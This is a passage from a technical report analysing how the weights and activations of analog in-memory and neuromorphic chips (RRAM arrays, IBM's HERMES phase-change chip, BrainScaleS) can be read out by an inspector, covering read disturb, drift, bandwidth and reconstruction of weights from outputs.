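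The protocol, which its developers call aggressive, is mild compared with the tests on the Winbond chip and those by Ezzadeen and colleagues. Its 0.675 seconds at 0.2 V is slightly longer than the half-second Winbond test, but the Winbond cells had between 0.3 and 0.7 V across them. By the formula for the Winbond chip's conducting cells, the protocol causes as much disturbance as 15 milliseconds at 0.3 V, or 4 nanoseconds at 0.7 V. Ezzadeen and colleagues tested cells in the high-resistance state for up to 10 seconds at 0.4 V.

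By the same formula, filaments start to widen after 6.6 seconds at 0.2 V, ten times as long as the devices spent under voltage. If the formula applied here, reading should not have reduced either network's accuracy. The write-and-verify filaments may have been far more fragile than Winbond's, or much of the loss may have been drift, which would have occurred over 25 hours without any reads. An unread write-and-verify copy would have separated the effects of reading and drift, but the experiment didn't include one. The result for the reset-only network is easier to interpret, because reading and drift together did little harm.

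A fully connected layer reads each weight once per image, so it would reach 45,000 reads in 25 minutes if it processed 30 camera images a second. The first layer of VGG-8 reads each weight 1,024 times per image and would reach 45,000 after 44 images. The devices were also left idle for almost two seconds after each read. Pauses reduce the damage, so the same reads in quick succession might do more. Individual weights may also have changed without affecting accuracy.

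For an inspector, though, 45,000 complete readouts is plenty. That would be one every hour for five years, if the devices tolerate reads spread over years as well as they tolerated these.

### Reversing the read voltage

Even when cells already hold their weights, the chip can alternate positive and negative reads. These shift the conductance in opposite directions, so successive disturbances should partly cancel.

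Shim and colleagues tested this on the Winbond chip at 0.4 V, aiming to keep each cell within 1% of its initial resistance. Negative reads changed the resistance faster than positive ones. For cells in the low state, the best schedule was 5.4 milliseconds of positive reading followed by 1.4 milliseconds of negative reading, equivalent to 540,000 positive and 140,000 negative reads of 10 nanoseconds each. The best ratio differed between states, but the chip reads all the cells in a column at once, whatever their states, so they must share one schedule. Shim and colleagues chose the schedule for the low state, which degrades fastest.

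In their simulation of VGG-8, this schedule kept accuracy above 80% for 1.36 million reads, 2.5 times as many as with positive reads alone. Accuracy swung as the middle-state cells moved in and out of the 1% range, because those cells held the weight zero, which affects accuracy most. Storing zero in the low state, where the schedule worked well, extended the limit to 3.26 million reads. The schedule requires adding switches at both ends of each column, so that the chip can apply the voltage and measure the current from either side, and a counter to time the reversals.

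Later simulations show a larger benefit from reading in both directions. Xun, Fieback and colleagues (2025), in *In-Field Monitoring and Preventing Read Disturb Faults in RRAMs*, fitted a device model to measurements and simulated complete circuits. Without protection, the simulated memory could start failing after 8,000 consecutive reads, but with two-way reads it still worked after a million. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, disturbance cut a network's accuracy from 86% to as little as 12.5%, and two-way reads restored it to as much as 84.2%.

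The cancellation is incomplete unless the effects of the two directions match. *Dynamic Detection and Mitigation of Read-disturb for Accurate Memristor-based Neural Networks* (Diware, Yaldagard and colleagues, 2024) argues that the asymmetry leads to wrong corrections. *Reinforcement bipolar read*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), notes that devices under earlier schemes of this kind eventually degraded. It proposes a schedule that pushes high-resistance cells towards even higher resistance and conducting cells towards even higher conductance. Device simulations predict that this works at 0.3 to 0.5 V. The scheme suits memory with two states, but an analog weight often lies between the extremes, and the scheme is designed to push cells out of that range.

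An inspector's own reads also count towards the schedule. If the inspector always reads with a positive voltage and the chip's counter doesn't register those reads, the positive phase runs longer than intended. The inspector also needs to know when each reading took place, because the same cell can give a slightly different value after a reversal than before it.

### A detector for drift

Even with better reading methods, weights can eventually drift too far, and the chip then has to reprogram them. Conventionally, it does this after a fixed number of reads, which requires a large counter and wastes energy when the weights are still good.

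Researchers at TU Delft have designed circuits that monitor conductance during operation and start reprogramming only when the drift passes a threshold (Yaldagard, Bende and colleagues, 2026, *Detection of Read-Disturb Effects in RRAM-Based Computation-in-Memory Architectures for Neural Networks*). In simulations calibrated on real devices, a chip with these circuits was up to four times as energy-efficient as one with periodic reprogramming.

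The 2024 design by Diware and colleagues checks a single column in each crossbar. Before deployment, software runs test data through the network and counts how often each column applies a read voltage to high-resistance cells. The design monitors the column with the highest count and stores an exact digital copy of its weights on the chip. During operation, a small digital circuit multiplies the inputs by this copy and compares the result with the output of the column's ADC. A mismatch means the analog weights have changed.

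Read disturb raises the column current, so the circuit first compensates by raising the thresholds between the ADC's output values, a sixteenth of a step at a time. After 16 adjustments, or one full step, it requests reprogramming. In simulation at a read voltage of 0.5 V, this method raised accuracy on a set of handwritten letters and digits from 33% to 66%. The added circuitry increased each crossbar unit's energy use by 2.2% and its area by 23.6%.

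The design assumes that reading affects only high-resistance cells. This is reasonable for its one-bit cells, because those not in the high-resistance state are fully conducting and have little room to drift. With multilevel cells, the choice of column would have to account for the fragile intermediate states.

This detector monitors the chip's internal state using currents that the network produces anyway, so it adds no reads and no read disturb, although the computation pauses while the ADC adjusts. It also sends out almost no data. Each comparison gives one bit, match or mismatch, and the rest of the chip receives only an occasional request to pause or reprogram.

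An inspector could use the number of adjustments so far, which fits in five bits, as a rough measure of how far the watched column has drifted. The count doesn't identify the cells responsible, and the other columns could have drifted by different amounts. The adjustments also make ordinary outputs less informative about the weights. The ADC can keep producing the correct number from a current that is too high, so an inspector who looked only at the outputs would underestimate the drift.

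### Busy weights and quiet cells

Reprogramming can also become rarer if the busiest weights occupy the cells that receive the least voltage. Some weights receive far more read pulses than others. Paul and colleagues define a cell's lifetime as

$$\text{lifetime in inferences} = \frac{\text{time under voltage before the cell changes state}}{\text{spikes per inference}},$$

where each spike, a brief voltage pulse, reads the cell once. The chip has to reprogram the network when the first cell reaches its limit, so the method looks for the arrangement with the longest minimum lifetime.

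In the simulated 128 × 128 crossbar, high-resistance cells took between 5,227 and 31,214 milliseconds to change state. Suppose one weight receives three one-millisecond spikes per image and another receives one. If the three-spike weight is in the most exposed cell and the one-spike weight is in the least exposed, the chip needs reprogramming after 5,227 / 3 ≈ 1,740 images. Swapping the two weights triples that interval to 5,227 images, because the one-spike weight now lasts that long and the three-spike weight lasts about 10,400.

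A real crossbar allows less freedom than this example because moving a neuron to another row or column moves all its weights together. An optimisation program has to find the best overall order. It also ignores weights whose drift barely affects accuracy, so they no longer determine when reprogramming is due. In simulations of five image classifiers, the method reduced the share of time spent reprogramming by an average of 35% compared with the group's previous method. These results rely on the formula for conducting cells, which gives intervals that are too long.

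Placement needs no new circuits, but someone has to profile the network in advance. The number of spikes through a weight depends on the input, so the arrangement may suit the training images better than the inputs the chip later receives. Paul and colleagues leave rearrangement during operation to future work.

The method also determines in advance which errors the chip may accumulate. It measures a weight's importance by accuracy on the training set, so a weight that matters only for rare inputs can count as unimportant. That weight may then drift for a long time before the chip reprograms it, and an inspector studying rare behaviour could read the wrong value.

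### What reprogramming erases

Reprogramming restores the network's accuracy by overwriting the state that an inspector may want to examine. If a chip misclassifies an image because several weights have drifted, and then reprograms itself, its weights no longer show the cause of the error. A drift detector makes this loss more likely because it triggers reprogramming when the weights have drifted furthest.

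Some of the lost information was never in the original file. In the reset-only array, every training pulse lowers the conductance of one device in a pair, so the sum of the two conductances is a rough record of how much training the weight has received. A pair at 100 and 80 µS represents the same weight as a pair at 60 and 40 µS, but the second pair has had more pulses. To continue learning when devices run out of range, the array's developers suggest reading the difference, returning both devices to a high conductance, and lowering one until the difference is restored. This would turn the second pair into the first, keeping the weight but erasing the record of its training.

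Rewriting such a network by write-and-verify would also replace its stable conductances with the kind that lost accuracy in the 25-hour test. Reprogramming it from its last backup erases anything it has learned since.

The remedy is to read the array before overwriting it. The reset-only array's developers estimate, from earlier hafnium-oxide work, that a write-and-verify update takes 387 picojoules per device. One of their own reads takes about 30 picojoules in the device, so a full readout before each reprogramming would add roughly 8% to the energy, not counting the converters. For a 256 × 256 array at 8 bits per cell, the saved copy would occupy 64 kilobytes.

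## IBM's phase-change chip: reading four million weights

A copy of one 256 × 256 array takes up 64 kilobytes. IBM's HERMES chip, which Le Gallo and colleagues described in December 2022, has 64 such arrays, which together hold 4,194,304 weights. The chip can measure all of them in about a fifth of a millisecond, but sending the measurements to a computer takes far longer.

### Sixty-four cores and a test board

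Each array sits in a core with its own converters and digital logic. A cell has four PCM devices, and its weight is proportional to

$$(g_1^+ + g_2^+) - (g_1^- + g_2^-).$$

HERMES adds up currents along rows instead of columns. Every row has its own ADC, which outputs two 12-bit numbers, one for positive and one for negative current.

The chip is 12 millimetres square. Each core has 72 pads for its supply voltages, but only a few for the serial interface that controls it. The chip sits on a test board with a programmable logic chip (an FPGA), and a host computer runs the experiments over Ethernet.

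In a later IBM demonstration, Büchel put a Transformer, the type of network behind language models, on the HERMES chip (*Automatically Deploying a Sequence-to-Sequence Transformer for Accelerated Discovery*). Slides by Le Gallo list HERMES as one of IBM's two recent analog prototypes. The other has 34 arrays of 512 × 512 cells, also with four PCM devices per weight, according to *Current Opinions on Memristor-Accelerated Machine Learning Hardware* (2025). In their 2026 work, Syed and colleagues improved the memory device itself and tested it in an array of only 10 × 8 cells.

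### A full scan in a fifth of a millisecond

Devices on the same row share a summing wire, so the chip has to read them one at a time. To use all the converters at once, it selects cells along a diagonal: row 1 with column 1, row 2 with column 2, and so on. Each of the 256 selected devices then has its own converter. The next diagonal pairs row 1 with column 2, row 2 with column 3, and finally row 256 with column 1. After 256 diagonals, the chip has selected every cell.

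For each diagonal, the chip precharges the circuit for 256 nanoseconds and then applies 0.2 V for 512 nanoseconds. One core therefore needs

$$256 \times (256 + 512)\ \text{ns} = 196{,}608\ \text{ns} \approx 0.2\ \text{ms},$$

and the whole chip needs no longer if all the cores scan at once. The 2017 prototype, with its one-microsecond reads, would take over four seconds for the same number of cells.

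At 24 bits per cell, the scan produces 100.7 million bits. To keep pace with the reads, they would have to leave the chip at

$$\frac{100.7\ \text{Mbit}}{0.1966\ \text{ms}} = 512\ \text{Gbit/s}.$$

The first stage after the converters is just fast enough. Each core's digital unit accepts one result per clock cycle, so at its maximum of 400 MHz it takes 640 nanoseconds to accept 256 results, while a read takes 768 nanoseconds. But sending the whole scan over Ethernet at 1 Gbit/s takes 0.1 seconds, about 500 times as long as the reads themselves. The serial interfaces might be even slower. At 10 Mbit/s, a rate chosen for illustration, a core's 1.6 million bits would take 0.16 seconds to send, even with all 64 cores sending at once.

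An inspector can shorten the transfer because most of the 24 bits are empty. The largest weights on HERMES correspond to a reading of 160 counts, which fits in 9 bits, including its sign. That reduces the scan to 38 million bits, which take 38 milliseconds to send over the same Ethernet link.

Reading the four devices in each cell separately would take up to four passes, or 0.8 milliseconds, and produce 201 million bits at 12 bits per device. The extra detail can matter because the same weight may come from one device or from two, and devices in different states change at different rates.

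### A terabit of activations per second

The chip's peak throughput is 63.1 trillion operations per second, counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations. One MVM on all 64 cores takes 2 × 4,194,304 ≈ 8.4 million operations. Full speed therefore means one MVM per core every

$$\frac{8.4 \times 10^{6}}{63.1 \times 10^{12}\ \text{per second}} = 133\ \text{ns}.$$

Each of these produces 64 × 256 = 16,384 outputs. At 8 bits per output, that is 131,072 bits every 133 nanoseconds, or about 1 Tbit/s. The chip would produce as much output data as a complete weight scan every tenth of a millisecond.

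HERMES can't sustain that rate. Its digital units take 640 nanoseconds for 256 results, which limits the 64 cores together to about 205 Gbit/s. The 133-nanosecond figure is also for a fast mode that handles positive and negative numbers together. For their experiments, Le Gallo and colleagues used a more accurate mode with four separate phases, which takes 520 nanoseconds and lowers the theoretical rate to 252 Gbit/s.

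Real networks produce less data. One network on HERMES captions photographs using a long short-term memory (LSTM) unit, which processes a sequence step by step and carries an internal memory forward. Each step takes 1.43 microseconds and computes 2,016 values that control this memory. Recording them at 8 bits each would take 11 Gbit/s. A deep layer of ResNet-9, an image classifier, produces 224 outputs every 1.52 microseconds, which would take 1.2 Gbit/s to record at the same precision. Each output is the sum of partial results from eight cores, so recording the partial results would take eight times the bandwidth.

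| Link | Full weight scan | One millisecond of outputs at peak speed | One second of the LSTM's control values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 0.10 s | 0.99 s | 11 s |
| 10 Gbit/s | 10 ms | 99 ms | 1.1 s |
| 100 Gbit/s | 1.0 ms | 9.9 ms | 0.11 s |

A 100 Gbit/s link could follow the LSTM in real time, and a 10 Gbit/s link would fall slightly behind. Neither could keep up with the whole chip at peak speed.

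An observer can currently get each layer's final outputs easily, because HERMES can't pass them to the next layer by itself. They travel through the FPGA on the test board, where a program could copy them without touching the analog circuits. Le Gallo and colleagues intend to keep this traffic on the chip in future designs, which would remove that access unless the designers added another way to read the outputs. IBM's 34-array chip already passes activations between arrays as pulses whose length represents the value, so an observer would have to time the pulses to get a digital record.

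### Recovering the weights from outputs

It is also possible to estimate the weights without reading any cell individually. The first column of the two-by-two example crossbar held devices of 2 and 5 µS. Suppose an observer doesn't know these values and calls them $a$ and $b$. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 V give a current of 0.9 µA, and inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 V give 1.2 µA:

$$0.2a + 0.1b = 0.9, \qquad 0.1a + 0.2b = 1.2.$$

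Only $a = 2$ and $b = 5$ satisfy both equations.

A row on HERMES has 256 unknown weights, and noise affects every output. The 2,048 random inputs that Le Gallo and colleagues used give eight equations for each unknown, and the best-fitting weight matrix is the one with the smallest total squared error:

$$\hat{W} = \operatorname*{argmin}_{W} \sum_{k=1}^{2048} \lVert y_k - W x_k \rVert^2.$$

Here $x_k$ is an input vector and $y_k$ the output the chip returned. If the noise in one output has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the inputs vary independently with standard deviation $s$, the typical error of an estimated weight is about

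$$\frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt{2048 - 257}} \approx \frac{\sigma}{42\,s}.$$

With only 300 inputs, the 42 would fall to about 6.6.

This method needs more time and data than a direct scan. The MVMs take just over a millisecond in the four-phase mode and output 268 million bits. But the method measures the weights as the array uses them. A single device often passes less than 1 µA, while the same converter must also handle the current of an entire row, up to about 100 µA on HERMES, so reading one device uses only a small part of the converter's range.

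Reading cells individually and estimating weights from the array's outputs can give different results. Büchel, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient descent-based programming of analog in-memory computing cores*, compared two ways of programming an earlier pair of IBM cores. The usual way adjusts each cell until its individual reading matches the target. Their alternative sends random inputs through the array and adjusts the cells to reduce the error in the outputs. This left the individual readings further from their targets but brought the weights estimated from the outputs closer to theirs. An image classifier's accuracy rose from 84.75% to 86.01%.

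An inspector who wants to know what the network computes should therefore trust the regression more than the individual readings. Investigating a faulty device would still require reading it directly, because the regression gives only one number for the four devices in a cell.

The regression also treats the array as a perfectly linear machine with constant weights. It divides the error in an output into two parts:

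$$y - Wx = (\hat{W}x - Wx) + (y - \hat{W}x).$$

The first part comes from weights that differ from the intended ones. The second part comes from everything that no fixed set of weights can explain, including read noise, nonlinear converters and voltage lost in the wires.

The voltage lost along the wire depends on which inputs are active together, because a larger total current causes a larger drop. Luquin, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing*, simulated a wire with 512 cells and found an output error of 2.54% relative to the normal spread of the outputs. A model with the voltage drop as its main source of error gave 2.31%, and PCM read noise added an error of similar size. Regression absorbs the average voltage drop into the estimated weights, but it can't represent how the drop changes from one input to the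 next.

On HERMES, this seems to have mattered little for the networks IBM tested. Simulations that included only weight errors and rounding came close to the measured accuracy. A reconstructed network could still give the wrong output for an unusual input that activates far more rows than normal.

An observer could also use the network's own inputs instead of random ones, which would add no reads and wouldn't interrupt the computation. But ordinary inputs are seldom independent. If two inputs always rise and fall together, the observer can learn only the sum of their weights from the outputs, and if an input stays at zero, the observer can learn nothing about its weights. The estimate would be less accurate for rare situations than for common ones, and the rare ones may be where an inspector most wants to look.

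### How long a scan stays accurate

PCM weights begin to drift as soon as programming ends. Under the drift law, $G(t) = G(t_0)\,(t/t_0)^{-\nu}$, each tenfold increase in the time since programming multiplies the conductance by $10^{-\nu}$. If $\nu$ is 0.05, for example, a device loses 11% of its conductance between one and ten seconds after programming, and 11% of the remainder between ten and a hundred seconds.

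A scan therefore stays accurate for longer if more time has passed since the chip was programmed. At this $\nu$, a conductance changes by 1% when the time since programming grows by a factor of $e^{0.01/0.05} = 1.22$. A scan taken an hour after programming is off by 1% after 13 minutes, while one taken after 30 days takes nearly a week to be off by that much. The transfer takes a tenth of a second over the slow gigabit Ethernet link. In that time, an hour-old conductance changes by about one part in a million, which is too little to blur the scan.

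HERMES can correct the drift that all its devices share by multiplying each core's outputs by a common factor, but differences in drift between devices remain. If two devices have equal conductances one second after programming but drift exponents of 0.04 and 0.06, the first conducts 32% more than the second after twelve days.

Temperature can shift a reading more than drift does. The conductance of a glassy region rises with temperature in proportion to $e^{-E_a/kT}$, where $E_a$ is an energy barrier. Syed and colleagues measured a barrier of 0.29 electronvolts in their glassy material, which implies a 44% increase in conductance between 27 and 37 °C. In their device, a thin conducting layer beside the glassy region carries most of the read current. This lowers the effective barrier to about 0.10 electronvolts and the increase to 13%. The layer also reduces drift by up to a factor of 20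 and read noise relative to the signal by a factor of four. An inspector comparing two scans needs to know the chip's temperature during each.

Read noise adds a new random error to every scan. Luquin and colleagues measured it at 0.2 V and found that it was larger relative to the signal in devices with low conductance. Their noise model predicts less noise when the circuit integrates for longer. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024), which reports experiments on a PCM chip with 256 × 256 arrays, distinguishes this noise from programming error, which stays fixed after the weight is written. A single scan records the programming error plus one random sample of the noise.

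These errors limit how accurately HERMES can represent a trained network. If it stores each weight in one device, its MVMs are about as accurate as those of a digital chip with 3-bit weights. With up to two devices per weight, the equivalent precision is between 3 and 4 bits. At that precision, ResNet-9 classified 92.81% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly on the chip, compared with 93.67% in software.

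An inspector may need to record more than 4 bits per weight. The 4-bit figure describes how closely the stored weights match the intended ones, but the network computes with the stored ones. If a cell that should read 40 counts actually reads 46, it multiplies its input by a number 15% too large. A 3-bit record covering −80 to 80 counts has steps more than 20 counts wide, so it could record both values as the same number.

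If training continues on the chip, a scan can go out of date much sooner. *Analog Alchemy* (2024) describes training a network on an earlier two-core HERMES chip. The method collects small corrections in a separate high-precision unit, so a scan of the PCM array would miss any corrections not yet written to it.

### Computing already reads the weights

Inspection adds little disturbance on a chip like HERMES, because a crossbar applies its read voltage to its weights every time it computes. The chip represents an input by the length of a voltage pulse, which lasts up to 127 nanoseconds in steps of one nanosecond. A scan reads each cell for 512 nanoseconds. If both use 0.2 V, one scan exposes a device to the read voltage for as long as four MVMs with the largest input. If the device were also under voltage during the precharge, one scan would equal six of these MVMs.

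If inputs average half the maximum, one scan exposes each device for as long as about eight MVMs do, or 11 microseconds of running the LSTM. Scanning the chip once a second for five years would expose each device for as long as running the LSTM continuously for half an hour.

At the same average input, regression with 2,048 random inputs exposes each device for about 250 times as long as a direct scan does, but this is only as much exposure as about 3 milliseconds of ordinary computation. If the observer uses the network's own inputs instead, regression adds no exposure.

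The comparison does not hold for weights that the network rarely uses, because an input of zero puts no voltage on its devices. If a row of weights receives a nonzero input only once in ten million LSTM steps, ordinary operation reads it about every 14 seconds. Scanning once a second would account for nearly all its exposure. An inspector may also care most about these weights, if they respond to rare and dangerous requests.

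It also fails if the inspector reads the devices differently than the network does. To average out noise, an inspector might read each device a thousand times, multiplying the exposure by a thousand. Raising the read voltage could be worse. HERMES supports up to 0.4 V, and in the hafnium-oxide cells on the Winbond chip, each extra 0.1 V made disturbance begin 45 times sooner.

A scan also takes time away from computing. The LSTM loses about 137 steps in a 0.2-millisecond pause, and would lose about 70,000 if it had to wait for gigabit Ethernet. A controller could avoid the long pause by reading one diagonal after every thousand steps. Each read would add 0.77 microseconds to 1.43 milliseconds of computing, a slowdown of about 0.05%. The full scan would then take 0.37 seconds and need only 275 Mbit/s, well within gigabit Ethernet's capacity.

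### What voltage does to a phase-change cell

If a scan does no more harm than computing, we still need to know how much harm computing does. PCM has an advantage over filament memristors here because heat switches it. *Energy and Scaling Limits of Phase-Change Memory* (Nir-Harwood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a common phase-change material crystallises above about 160 °C and melts at about 600 °C.

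HERMES programs its devices with currents of 125 to 700 µA. A 0.2 V read of its most conductive devices, at about 100 kilohms, draws 2 µA and produces 0.4 µW of heat. If a 125 µA programming pulse at 1 V (an illustrative voltage) heats a device to just below its melting point, a read would warm it by less than 2 °C. This heat also disperses between reads, whereas displaced vacancies in an oxide filament accumulate.

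An electric field can affect the glassy state without much heat, though the clearest measurements come from very different conditions. Khan, Talukder and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating and Stopping Resistance Drift in Phase Change Memory Cells*, tested cells about half a micrometre long, mostly at low temperatures. They tracked drift with sweeps between −0.3 and 0.3 V. Sweeps up to 6 V also left the cells' state unchanged, but sweeps up to 25 V accelerated the drift. Within minutes, two of these stronger sweeps brought a cell to the resistance it would normally reach after 35 days at −73 °C. Near room temperature, the effect was weak or absent.

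HERMES uses a much lower voltage, but its glassy regions are also much thinner, and the field is the voltage divided by the thickness. The harmless 6 V sweeps produced a field of about 12 megavolts per metre. A voltage of 0.2 V produces the same field across a glassy region 16 nanometres thick. *Stopping Resistance Drift in Phase Change Memory Cells* (2022) reports a stronger response above about 21 megavolts per metre, which 0.2 V would produce across 9.5 nanometres. Devices in intermediate states could have glassy regions that thin. The low-temperature results therefore don't rule out some read disturb in those devices, although the weak effect near room temperature makes a large disturbance unlikely.

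Any such disturbance would lower the conductance, as drift does, so an inspector would need a group of unread devices to tell the two apart. Ordinary computing would cause most of the disturbance.

Reading does disturb PCM in some memory chips that use selectors instead of transistors. A selector switches on only above a certain voltage. *Read Disturbances in Cross Point Phase Change Memory Arrays* (Hong, Ban and colleagues) explains that after the circuit applies the large voltage needed to turn on the selector, a surge of current passes through the memory device and can change its state. *Read Disturbance in Cross-Point Phase-Change Memory Arrays-Part II* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2023) connects the surge to melting inside the cell. HERMES uses transistors, which a separate control wire switches on, so its devices never need more than the small read voltage.

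## Analog spiking chips: BrainScaleS, DYNAP-SE2 and TEXEL

HERMES converts every array output into a number for the next layer, so an observer can copy the activations from existing traffic. Analog spiking chips have no converters in the computation path. Their neurons send each other only spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing events. The membrane potential, which triggers a spike when it crosses a threshold, stays inside the neuron as a voltage or a current.

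On the BrainScaleS chips from Heidelberg University, it is the voltage $V$ on a capacitor. The simplest version of the neuron follows

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = -g\,(V - V_{\text{leak}}) + I.$$

The voltage $V$ across the capacitor $C$ is physical, not computed as a number. Incoming spikes deliver the current $I$, which charges the capacitor, while a leak of conductance $g$ pulls $V$ back towards its resting value. When $V$ reaches the threshold, a comparator emits a digital pulse and a switch resets the capacitor.

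Spikes are easy to export, since each one is sent as the address of the neuron that fired. The weights in BrainScaleS are also accessible because its synapses store them in ordinary digital memory, with 4 bits each in the first generation and 6 in the second. Activations are harder to read. A silent neuron may be at rest or just below its threshold, and its spike output is the same in both cases.

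### Copying a voltage without draining it

Aamir, Stradmann and colleagues (2018), in *An Accelerated LIF Neuronal Network Array*, describe the readout circuit of a 32-neuron prototype for BrainScaleS-2. The neuron's capacitor has at most 2.36 picofarads (pF), while the line to the measuring instrument has at least 16 pF. Suppose a switch connected the two directly, with the capacitor at 0.8 V and the line at zero. The charge would spread over both, leaving

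$$0.8 \times \frac{2.36}{2.36 + 16} \approx 0.10\ \text{V}.$$

The measurement would erase most of the membrane potential. While the line stayed connected, the neuron would also need about eight times as much charge to raise its voltage by the same amount.

Each neuron therefore has a buffer, an amplifier that copies its input voltage using current from the power supply. The buffer's input is an insulated transistor gate, which draws almost no steady current, but its capacitance still loads the neuron slightly. If the gate adds 10 femtofarads (an illustrative value), the neuron's capacitance rises by 0.4% and a time constant of 10 microseconds becomes 40 nanoseconds longer. The buffer can read either the membrane potential or one of two synaptic input lines, so this load moves when the observer selects a different signal.

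The copy is also slightly blurred. The switch at the buffer's output and the load outside the chip together form a low-pass filter, which weakens fast changes. At 1.15 MHz, the copy of an oscillation is 1 decibel, or 11%, too small. If the filter behaves like a single resistor and capacitor, this implies a cutoff frequency of 2.26 MHz and a time constant of

$$\tau = \frac{1}{2\pi \times 2.26\ \text{MHz}} \approx 70\ \text{ns}.$$

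The copy then lags 70 nanoseconds behind a steadily rising voltage. This hardly matters for a neuron with a time constant of 10 microseconds, but users can also set the prototype's neurons to 0.25 microseconds, less than four times the lag.

The buffer also draws power. In simulation it uses up to 127 µW, compared with about 10 µW for the neuron, so the chip switches it off when nobody is reading. Running one buffer for each of the 512 neurons on a full-size chip would take up to 65 mW, compared with about 5 mW for the neurons. The extra heat and supply current could disturb nearby analog circuits, and buffering doesn't prevent this. It can't happen on a large scale on the prototype, because all the buffers share one output line and the observer can watch only one neuron at a time.

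### Twelve neurons out of 200,000

The first-generation system, BrainScaleS-1, is an uncut silicon wafer 20 centimetres across. It carries 384 chips with 512 neurons each, or 196,608 neurons in total. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (Schmidt, Montes and colleagues, 2023) describes how a membrane potential is read from the wafer. A switchable amplifier in the neuron drives one of two stronger output buffers on the chip. Each group of eight chips shares two output channels, so the wafer has 96 analog channels, each serving 2,048 neurons. Twelve 12-bit ADCs, each switching between eight channels, can sample 12 neurons at once.

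The voltage halves on the way to the converter because the output buffer and the converter's input each have a resistance of 50 ohms. This electrical loading affects only the copy, and the software corrects for it with stored calibration data.

Spikey, an earlier Heidelberg chip, had 384 neurons, of which an oscilloscope could record up to eight in parallel (Jeltsch, Pfeil and colleagues, 2013, *Six networks on a universal neuromorphic computing substrate*). The wafer has 512 times as many neurons but allows only 1.5 times as many simultaneous recordings. Each additional analog recording needs its own wire, connector and converter, while adding neurons takes only more silicon.

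To follow every neuron on the wafer, an observer might want one sample per millisecond of biological time, or 1 kHz. The wafer typically runs 10,000 times faster than biology, so the converters would have to take 10 million samples per second from each neuron. At 8 bits per sample, that is

$$196{,}608 \times 10^{7}\ \text{per second} \times 8\ \text{bits} \approx 15.7\ \text{Tbit/s}.$$

Running the same network only 1,000 times faster than biology would reduce the data rate to 1.6 Tbit/s. The wafer's 48 gigabit Ethernet links carry at most 48 Gbit/s, about 0.3% of the higher rate.

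The total amount of data is less of a problem because the experiments are so short. One biological second lasts a tenth of a millisecond on the wafer and would produce 1.6 gigabits, which the 48 links could send in 33 milliseconds. Memory beside the wafer could hold the data until it is sent, as Spikey's circuit board already did for spikes. The harder limit applies before the data reaches that memory, because the recording would need 196,608 simultaneous conversions and the wafer has wires for only 96.

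This shortage has limited what the wafer's builders know about it. The membrane voltage is the only analog property of a neuron they can record directly, so they infer the others from it. For example, they measure a neuron's refractory period, the pause after each spike, by making the neuron fire continuously and timing the gaps between spikes.

Synapses are harder to calibrate. Each neuron receives input through 110 circuits called synapse drivers, which makes 21.6 million neuron-driver combinations on the wafer. With 12 recordings at a time, each lasting one second (an illustrative figure), measuring every combination once would take 21 days. Covering all 16 weight values and four reference settings would take 3.7 years. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that a full calibration wasn't possible in a reasonable time, so they measured a sample of the circuits and applied the average behaviour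 to the whole wafer.

### Processors beside the neurons

The BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses and runs 1,000 times faster than biology. Sampling all its neurons once per biological millisecond would produce 4.1 Gbit/s at 8 bits per sample. *A scalable approach to modeling on accelerated neuromorphic hardware* (Müller, Arnold and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of converter on the chip. The membrane ADC records single neurons at high resolution, and two columnar ADCs, one for each half of the chip, measure many columns in parallel.

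In *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, Kaiser, Müller and Schemmel (2026) recorded a neuron on the chip for 1.6 milliseconds at a time and reduced each recording to 10,000 points to save disk space. The membrane ADC must therefore have delivered more than 6 million samples per second, or at least six per biological millisecond.

The columnar ADCs have lower resolution in both time and value. *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (Grübl, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2019) describes them as single-slope converters. In such a converter, a reference voltage rises steadily, and the time it takes to reach a column's voltage gives that column's digital value. The design is compact, but each additional bit doubles the conversion time. With an illustrative clock of 250 MHz, an 8-bit conversion takes 256 steps, or about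 one microsecond, and a 10-bit conversion takes about four microseconds.

These converters send data to two processors on the chip, which were added mainly for learning. Each synapse measures how closely the spikes arriving at it coincide with those of its neuron, and stores the result as analog voltages. The processors read these voltages through the converters, one row of synapses at a time, and adjust the weights. At one microsecond per row, reading the 256 rows in each half would take a quarter of a second of biological time, so the last row in a complete readout would be that much newer than the first.

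The same processors can also measure membrane potentials, so they could monitor the neurons, process the data on the chip and send out only the results. If a program sent one average for every 1,000 samples from each neuron, the data rate would fall from 4.1 Gbit/s to 4.1 Mbit/s.

The programmer has to choose in advance what such a program keeps, because each processor has 16 kilobytes of its own memory. Even with no room left for the program, that would hold only 64 one-byte samples from each of the 256 neurons in the processor's half of the chip, or 64 milliseconds of biological time. The processors can also use external memory, but the data then has to leave the chip.

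Data that the program discards can't be recovered. For example, a potential that stays at 0.6 V and one that alternates between 0.4 and 0.8 V can have the same average, so the average can't be used to tell them apart, although only the second may come close to the threshold. The experiment by Kaiser and colleagues gives some idea of how much a more careful summary can lose, although they did the analysis off the chip. They tried to infer seven settings of a neuron from its response to a one-millisecond current. One estimator received 12 hand-picked features, such as the firing rate and the depth of the dip after a spike. Another learned its own summary from the complete voltage trace.

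Both estimators found settings that reproduced the number and rhythm of the spikes. The estimator given the complete trace narrowed the settings down further, and neurons configured with its estimates followed the original voltage more closely between spikes. Part of the difference may come from the estimators' different architectures and training. The setting for how strongly each spike dampens the neuron's later activity remained very uncertain even with the complete trace.

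*Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (2024) notes that the on-chip processors have no direct access to spikes or to the membrane ADC's data, which limits what they can observe. Monitoring can also disturb the network without acting on any neuron directly. If one processor handles both learning and monitoring, the extra work may delay the weight updates.

An inspector outside the chip would also have to trust the program, which can change the network as well as read it. As a partial check, the inspector could use the membrane ADC to record one neuron directly, compare the recording with the program's report, and repeat the test on other neurons chosen at random.

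### One neuron per core

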